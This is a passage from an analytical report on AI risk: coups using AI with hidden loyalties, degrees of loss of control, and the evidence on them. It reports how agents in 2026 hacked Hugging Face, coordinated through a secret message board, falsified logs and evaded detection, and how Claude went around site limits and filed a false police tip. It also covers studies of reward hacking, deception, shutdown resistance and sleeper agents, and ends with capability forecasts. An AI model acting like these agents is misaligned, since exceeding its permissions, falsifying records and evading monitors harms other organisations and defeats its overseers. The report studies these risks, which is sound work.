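The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader objection, which he directs at both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. Their scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse, but hardly any that slows the process down. Jedlička expects people to organize, resist and fight over AI, and thinks they may do so well before it can replace them, because people respond to what they believe is coming. (This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose citizens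 do resist surveillance and riot, but in her story their resistance only makes the crisis worse.)

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind their rivals. Resistance could fail for these reasons, but it might not, especially early on, while governments still depend on most people's work and votes. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to lower the probability of the full chain, but it doesn't change the class of the risk, because none of the resistance he describes depends on whether superintelligence exists.

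Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements that could show the process happening, including labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Wages alone could be misleading, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks and then collapse before automation is complete. The other measurements could also mislead, because people could delegate a lot to AI and still be able to take back control.

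The loss of influence would become an observed risk if AI did most of the work in some country, and large majorities repeatedly tried and failed to change policies they could once have changed. The risk would look lower, and the central link in the argument much weaker, if a government got little of its revenue from wages but still lost elections, gave up power and improved public services.

### Seizing power with AI

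A small group could also use the same change to take power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. A coup can fail because soldiers won't shoot or officials won't cooperate. AI that replaced those people could remove this obstacle, and the report describes three ways this might happen.

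The most direct of these risks is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. For example, an army under pressure from a rival country might quickly replace soldiers with robots. If its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, the robots will follow an illegal order in some situations.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace most of the staff with obedient AI and order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually control military equipment. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but only as demonstrations.

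A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military systems. They might not need to control a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

A coup of this kind can happen without misaligned AI, and perfectly obedient AI is part of the danger. But all three routes require AI far more advanced than the systems that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report. The report focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

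Whether this requires superintelligence depends on the route. Robot soldiers and AI officials would only need to do roughly as well as the people they replaced, and the leader would benefit because they would never refuse orders. Seizing one country in this way is therefore an intermediate risk. Forethought also describes a leader with sole access to millions of superintelligent systems, which clearly belongs with the risks that depend on superintelligence. Its most extreme outcome, in which the plotters use their country's lead in AI to control the whole world indefinitely, probably belongs there too, because holding on to power against every other country would take much more than obedient soldiers.

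Governments and armies have strong reasons not to deploy machines that someone could turn against them. Generals would probably test the systems, courts and legislators would demand limits, and rival companies would have AI of their own. Forethought agrees that there would be scrutiny, but argues that military competition could rush the decision, that tests might miss a secret loyalty, and that a popular leader could push through changes despite protests. It also admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections it recommends. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers and setting technical limits that no single person can switch off would be harder to undo than other protections.

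Forethought is fairly optimistic that such measures could make the risk very low if work on them begins early. The disagreement is therefore more about whether institutions will protect themselves in time than about what AI could do. Both sides rely mostly on theory, supported by the history of ordinary coups and a few laboratory demonstrations.

An AI-enabled coup would become an observed risk if a leader took or kept power illegally and records showed that AI had carried out orders that soldiers or officials had refused, or had replaced the people whose refusal would have stopped the attempt. Using AI only to write propaganda would not count. The risk would fall if auditors could reliably find loyalties that another team had hidden in advanced models, and armed forces enforced a rule that no one person could command enough AI systems to stage a coup.

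## What has and has not been observed of losing control over AI

In a loss of control, AI systems do things that nobody asked for, and their developers can no longer reliably predict or steer them. This differs from a coup carried out with AI, which would depend on systems that follow instructions. People use the phrase "loss of control" for everything from an unwanted purchase to the end of humanity, so whether it has already happened depends on which outcome they mean.

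### Three degrees

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into three degrees using two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from acting further and halting what it has already set off.

| Degree | Severity | Persistence | Example |
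|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Losses below about $1.4 billion | People can stop it easily and cheaply | An agent deletes a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, short of existential catastrophe | People can stop it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and recovery is slow |
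| Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe | Nobody can ever stop or reverse it | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control. They could estimate the cost of 12, of which eight were bounded and four were strict. Because none fell below the boundary, they concluded that researchers usually mean something larger than a deviation when they discuss loss of control, and that a deviation shouldn't count as loss of control.

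Other definitions are much broader. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) counts any action outside what the operator authorised, whatever the AI's aim, as long as it changes something in the outside world and no safeguard stops it. The deleted database meets that definition but not the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. Stating how much control was lost avoids this dispute, which is mostly about wording.

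Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic cost as a stand-in for both measures when they set out their three degrees. A program that did almost no damage but that nobody could remove would therefore count only as a deviation, although it would be alarming. An incident's cost and persistence are better judged separately.

### What experiments had found by mid-2025

The table shows the grades Uuk and colleagues assigned to their eight properties, using studies of models released up to mid-2025. The grades rate the evidence and are not probabilities. The counts add up to 25 because some of the 19 studies covered more than one property.

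| Property | Meaning | Studies for | Studies against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score by an unintended route | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
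| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |

The six identical grades are based on very different amounts of evidence. The evidence for goal misgeneralization comes from a single study, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that the model in it may have behaved inconsistently instead of pursuing a different goal. The evidence on reward hacking is more specific. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Some models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, without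 being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in invented crises where each faced shutdown, and found that models acted to prevent it. However, the scenarios made a harmful action the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal. A model might have taken that action because it was solving a puzzle or playing a part, rather than because it had a general tendency to protect itself.

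The two studies of AI self-replication reached different results. Pan and colleagues found that models could copy themselves in a test environment, while Black and colleagues found that models were not good enough at the separate skills that replication would require. Neither group tested an AI on the whole process of getting resources, avoiding detection and continuing to run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

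In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well several of its models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It ran them without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

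Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them started a message board that others soon found. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in the five days after the board started. Some agents assigned work to others, and about 700 joined the attack.

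Avcioglu (2026) reported that between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they reasoned as if the scoring program would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. The program did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

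Agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. Where the agents' reasoning explained the falsification, it was meant to fool the scoring program, not the people at OpenAI.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in anyway. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

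#### How long it took to notice

In late May, during training, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. When agents caused an outage on July 4, the people who handled it did not know how significant this behavior was. Their repairs happened to wipe an earlier message board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

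Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had got into its systems, though it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models.

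The incident was a deviation in terms of cost, since no public estimate of the damage comes near $1.4 billion and the breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. It is harder to classify by persistence. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending their runs once it knew what was happening, but it took more than a week to find out, and it describes the cost and delay to its research as significant. The incident therefore only partly fits the description "easy and cheap to stop", and in this respect it resembles a small bounded loss of control.

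The attack also makes some of the mid-2025 grades seem out of date. There is now evidence of reward hacking and agency from real systems that belonged to someone else, which no laboratory study could provide. Situational awareness, the one property graded "weakly implausible", now looks much more plausible. The agents correctly reasoned that they were in a test, and some found and read the paper describing it. They were wrong about the scoring program, but they could hardly have made that mistake without knowing a good deal about their situation.

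### Claude on real websites

Anthropic disclosed two sets of incidents in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the more serious set, four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet.

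Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The second set is milder. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its own web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

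In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on July 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). It did so during an exercise that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. The tip was marked as spam in police records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

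It isn't clear that Claude broke a rule when it submitted the false murder tip. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The definition in *The Missing Boundary* would count the second case as a loss of control but might not count the first, although a false murder tip could do far more harm.

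All the October cases are deviations, since they did little damage and were easy to stop. The time it took to find them is more worrying. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, ten weeks after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The January break-in went unrecognised for about seven months. People can't correct behaviour they haven't noticed, so slow detection could let a small problem grow into a large one. It also means a harm can occur well before anyone can count it as observed.

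Such behaviour extends beyond these two companies' best-known failures. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents made by leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents include agents escaping from a test, inventing results or doing things their users did not want.

### A warning shot or a badly secured test

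OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and considers it evidence that capable agents can now get past technical controls, cooperate through forbidden channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agrees in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last such warning.

Critics see a more ordinary failure. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured place to work. *An AI Security Facepalm*, by the consultancy Forrester, also describes agents that pursued a narrow evaluation goal.

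The evidence supports the critics on several points. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the transcripts, found the same motive. OpenAI later measured how often the model tried to compromise infrastructure during the test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also concluded that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

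*The Missing Boundary* reports an experiment that ran agents 1,800 times while varying the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the rules and the opportunity to break them. According to the summary in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), agents broke the rules only when the researchers had both weakened them and left open a way to break them. The violations disappeared when the researchers restored the rules.

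But a security failure and a misaligned model can both explain the attack. Better security would probably have prevented it, though the model would have been just as inclined to cheat. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. This is misalignment in the plain sense of pursuing objectives the developers did not intend.

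The Breakthrough paper rejects that concept as incoherent because people disagree about what an AI ought to do. That disagreement makes some questions hard to answer, but not this one, since nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company.

The same essay claims that every high-profile incident came from a test designed to push models to their limits. That is true of the Hugging Face attack and Claude's four break-ins. It fits the October cases less well, because one happened while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for work, and the false tip came from an exercise on ordinary web pages. Neither did much harm, however, so the essay's narrower claim still holds: there is no clear evidence of *dangerous* misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

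Companies may have reasons to prefer either explanation. An alarming account can advertise how capable a model is, while blaming a configuration error can make the model look safe. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its own incidents to misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

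The critics' interpretation matters most for the more severe outcomes, such as a takeover, which would require lasting goals. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test is over. The Hugging Face agents went slightly beyond their own tests. Some stopped working on their assigned tasks to gather access and information that might be useful to the whole group, and some risked failing so that other agents could learn from the attempt. This is evidence that agents can gain power as a means to an end, but the behavior lasted only days and served a shared interest in cheating on one test.

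### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models that existed by July 15, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. It argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment remained.

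METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

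The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. A model's aims hardly matter if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that protection disappears as models improve, and it may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data to assess a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and a judgment based on what the July models couldn't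 do doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Which links have been observed

A chain that runs from a disobedient agent to a permanent loss of control would include most of these links:

| Link | Observed outside experiments? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside their instructions | Yes | Hugging Face; some of Claude's form submissions |
| Many agents cooperate without permission | Yes | The message board |
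| Agents break into other organizations' systems | Yes | Hugging Face; Claude's four break-ins |
| Agents falsify records of what they did | Yes, on a small scale | False entries aimed at a scoring program |
| Developers take days or months to notice | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| An AI copies itself elsewhere and keeps running there | No known case | Two experiments that disagree |
| The damage reaches a national scale | No | Scenarios |
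| The AI keeps defeating people's attempts to stop it | No | Experiments with invented crises |

The end point "A large group of agents attacks another company without anyone's instruction" was an intermediate risk at the start of 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face made it an observed one. Bounded loss of control is still an intermediate risk because it would require more damage and a slower recovery than that attack, but not superintelligence. Strict loss of control requires an AI that defeats every attempt to stop it, everywhere and permanently. By the substitution test, it depends on superintelligence unless many human-level AIs could do the same.

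Lasting resistance to correction is therefore the most important part of losing control that has not been observed. The closest case in 2026 was the return of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI wiped the first board while repairing its systems, and that agents soon built another by a completely different method. But the agents that built the second board came from tests OpenAI launched on July 8, after the first was wiped. They met similar obstacles and found a similar way around them because the repairs had changed the systems and not the model. Resistance would mean that agents noticed people trying to correct them and acted to prevent it.

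The attack on Hugging Face had slowed by July 12, when its main coordinators' runs had ended. A week later OpenAI began shutting down the remaining tests, and there is no public evidence that agents resisted, even though some had administrator access to a research cluster by then. This is only weak evidence that such models would accept being stopped. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they may have had no warning of the shutdown or no reason to think that avoiding it would help.

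Outside investigators can't yet settle how the agents responded to correction, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's efforts to stop them fell outside that period, so the public record of their response comes from OpenAI alone.

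## Premises about whether and when superintelligence arrives

Permanent collapse after a cyberattack, extinction through disease and strict loss of control all depend on superintelligence, unless a large population of human-level AIs could do the same work. How seriously to take these risks therefore depends partly on whether, and how soon, an AI could greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. People who expect superintelligence soon usually argue that nothing about intelligence rules it out, that current trends lead to it, and that AI will speed up its own development. Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

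### Whether superintelligence is possible

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence isn't well defined, especially when comparing species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think it is more useful to ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because of better tools and institutions. If AI is another tool, a cleverer AI may give more power to the people who control it.

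The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker thinks that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism good at solving some problems and not others. He adds that it needs knowledge about the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

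In his October 2026 reply, Alexander argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument for superintelligence requires no more philosophical a notion of intelligence than that. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper that purported to prove machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, even though other comparisons are less clear, such as with a snake that is longer than a person but much thinner.

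Alexander also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Models that are better at grammar also tend to be better at trivia and programming. This is good evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together. But the research compares AI models with each other, so it doesn't show that their weakest abilities will catch up with people's. Alexander expects them to, because a system that keeps improving should eventually pass humans even at its weakest skills.

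The objection about scales barely weakens Bostrom's definition, which compares AI with people domain by domain. An AI could be vastly better than people at chemistry, and better by a somewhat smaller margin at law, without anyone needing to combine the two into one number.

A stronger objection is that some abilities may have a ceiling not far above the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but think few real-world tasks leave so much room for improvement. Elections, for example, depend partly on chance events that nobody can foresee. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

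The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that ceilings exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. In forecasting, for example, researchers identified "superforecasters" who did better than the professional pundits someone in 1980 might have taken as the limit, and then found ways to combine many people's forecasts that did better still. There is no particular reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be.

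This reply is convincing that superintelligence is possible, but less convincing about how much difference it would make. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. An AI could exceed every human forecaster and still be unable to predict a war that depends on one leader's mood. Pinker's point about knowledge also still holds, since even a brilliant chemist has to test a new compound to learn what it does. Both points count against treating superintelligence as all-powerful.

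Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions make their view testable. The case for a ceiling near human performance would be much weaker if AI clearly beat trained teams over several hundred questions about elections and wars. It would be stronger if several more generations of models improved greatly at mathematics and programming but stayed below ordinary professionals at the same few kinds of work.

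### What METR's time horizons measure

Even if superintelligence is possible, current methods might not lead to it. The best-known evidence that they could is METR's "time horizons", which estimate how long a task AI can complete.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then let an AI agent attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

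p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because an agent has a 50% chance when t equals h. If b is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about 7 hours, and at 21% of tasks that take 100 hours.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The agent may finish much sooner, or run for days and fail. The tasks are mostly software problems whose answers METR can check, so the horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all jobs that take people 27 hours.

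METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

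People close to the work have found the trend hard to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, describes a forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster decided that 24 was far too low. The November figure was close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

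The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But plausible errors in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. The analyst did not have the data to check this.

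Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have been rapid because models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

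### One extrapolation and what it leaves out

Suppose the best horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times as long. Reaching that length would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, so in autumn 2028 AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an employee a year.

The result depends heavily on where the line starts and how steep it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The table repeats the calculation with Naam's figure for OpenAI and with METR's older doubling time.

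| Starting point in November 2026 | Doubling time | Date for tasks of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, on METR's tasks | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 27 hours at 50% success, on METR's tasks | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, on OpenAI's real work | 3.6 months | Autumn 2030 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, on OpenAI's real work | 7 months | Spring 2034 |

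If the fast doubling continues, starting from a horizon of 16 minutes instead of 27 hours delays the date by only two years, so the growth rate on real work matters more than the current gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own figures, in *Research acceleration* (2026), suggest faster progress at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete at least 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. The agents seem to be improving faster at completing long tasks some of the time than at completing them reliably.

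Success also varied a lot by type of work, which a single average time horizon doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents cooperate or compete, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. An agent can often try again after deleting a file during a test, but it may not be able to after deleting a customer's records.

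METR has begun testing models on more open-ended work. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not judge any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody can yet fit a reliable doubling time to this improvement.

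Some skills also require experience that a test suite can't provide. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Developers had to make the cars safe enough to drive in slightly harder conditions before they could collect the data for the next improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever learning requires experiments on people, as in medicine and economic policy.

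The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Better AI could learn more from each mile or patient. This would shorten many delays, but not all. A more efficient researcher might need fewer patients to test a drug, but would still have to wait five years to see its five-year effects.

A year-long horizon would mean that an AI had an even chance of completing year-long tasks that a skilled person can also complete, mostly in software. Such an AI would be something like a very good automated programmer. Predicting superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything, requires a further argument. The estimate would deserve more weight if horizons on companies' real work reached several days at 80% success and METR started using evaluations that AI had designed. It would deserve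 less if scores on checkable tasks kept doubling for another year while open-ended work barely improved.

### AI that improves AI

The further argument is usually that AI will take over AI research. A better model writes code faster and tests more ideas, which helps its developer build the next model sooner. That model does even more of the research, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is a modern version of I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines.

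Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so using AI to improve AI accelerates progress only if better AI speeds up research by more than ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research go s times as fast, but the next doubling requires d times as much research. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates only if s is greater than d.

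To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If s is 2 and d is 1.5, the next three take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. At that rate, the equation would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process. If s is 1.5 and d is 2, the next three take about 16, 21 and 28 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more.

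The most obvious limit is computing power. AI can suggest thousands of ideas in an afternoon, but someone has to test them, and large experiments occupy many chips for a long time. Let w be the share of research time that AI doesn't shorten, such as waiting for experiments, and let g be how much faster everything else becomes. Research as a whole then goes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/g)

times as fast. However large g becomes, the speedup can never exceed 1/w.

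Reports from Anthropic's staff provide rough numbers for this equation. Users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR estimates that the company's progress has about doubled. If g is 12 and AI caused the whole doubling, w is about 45%, and even infinitely fast researchers would reach only 2.2 times the original pace. But people may greatly overestimate their own productivity. If g is 3, w is 25% and the limit is 4 times the original pace.

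These limits can also change. AI could choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models or get more work out of the same chips, and a company can buy more chips. OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests that computing power is still very valuable to them. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep advanced coding agents for three months. That is a large share, but it also implies that most would not give up half.

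*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides evidence that AI progress doesn't require ever-larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

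Kaplan also compared models' overall capability with their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better (lower) loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Later training can therefore make a model much more capable without a better base model. This weakens the argument that the size of the first training run limits self-improvement, though later training and the experiments behind it also need chips.

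Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means proportionally more progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but points out that gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

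### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the loop. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

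The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its rivals, or it may tune its models less closely to the tests.

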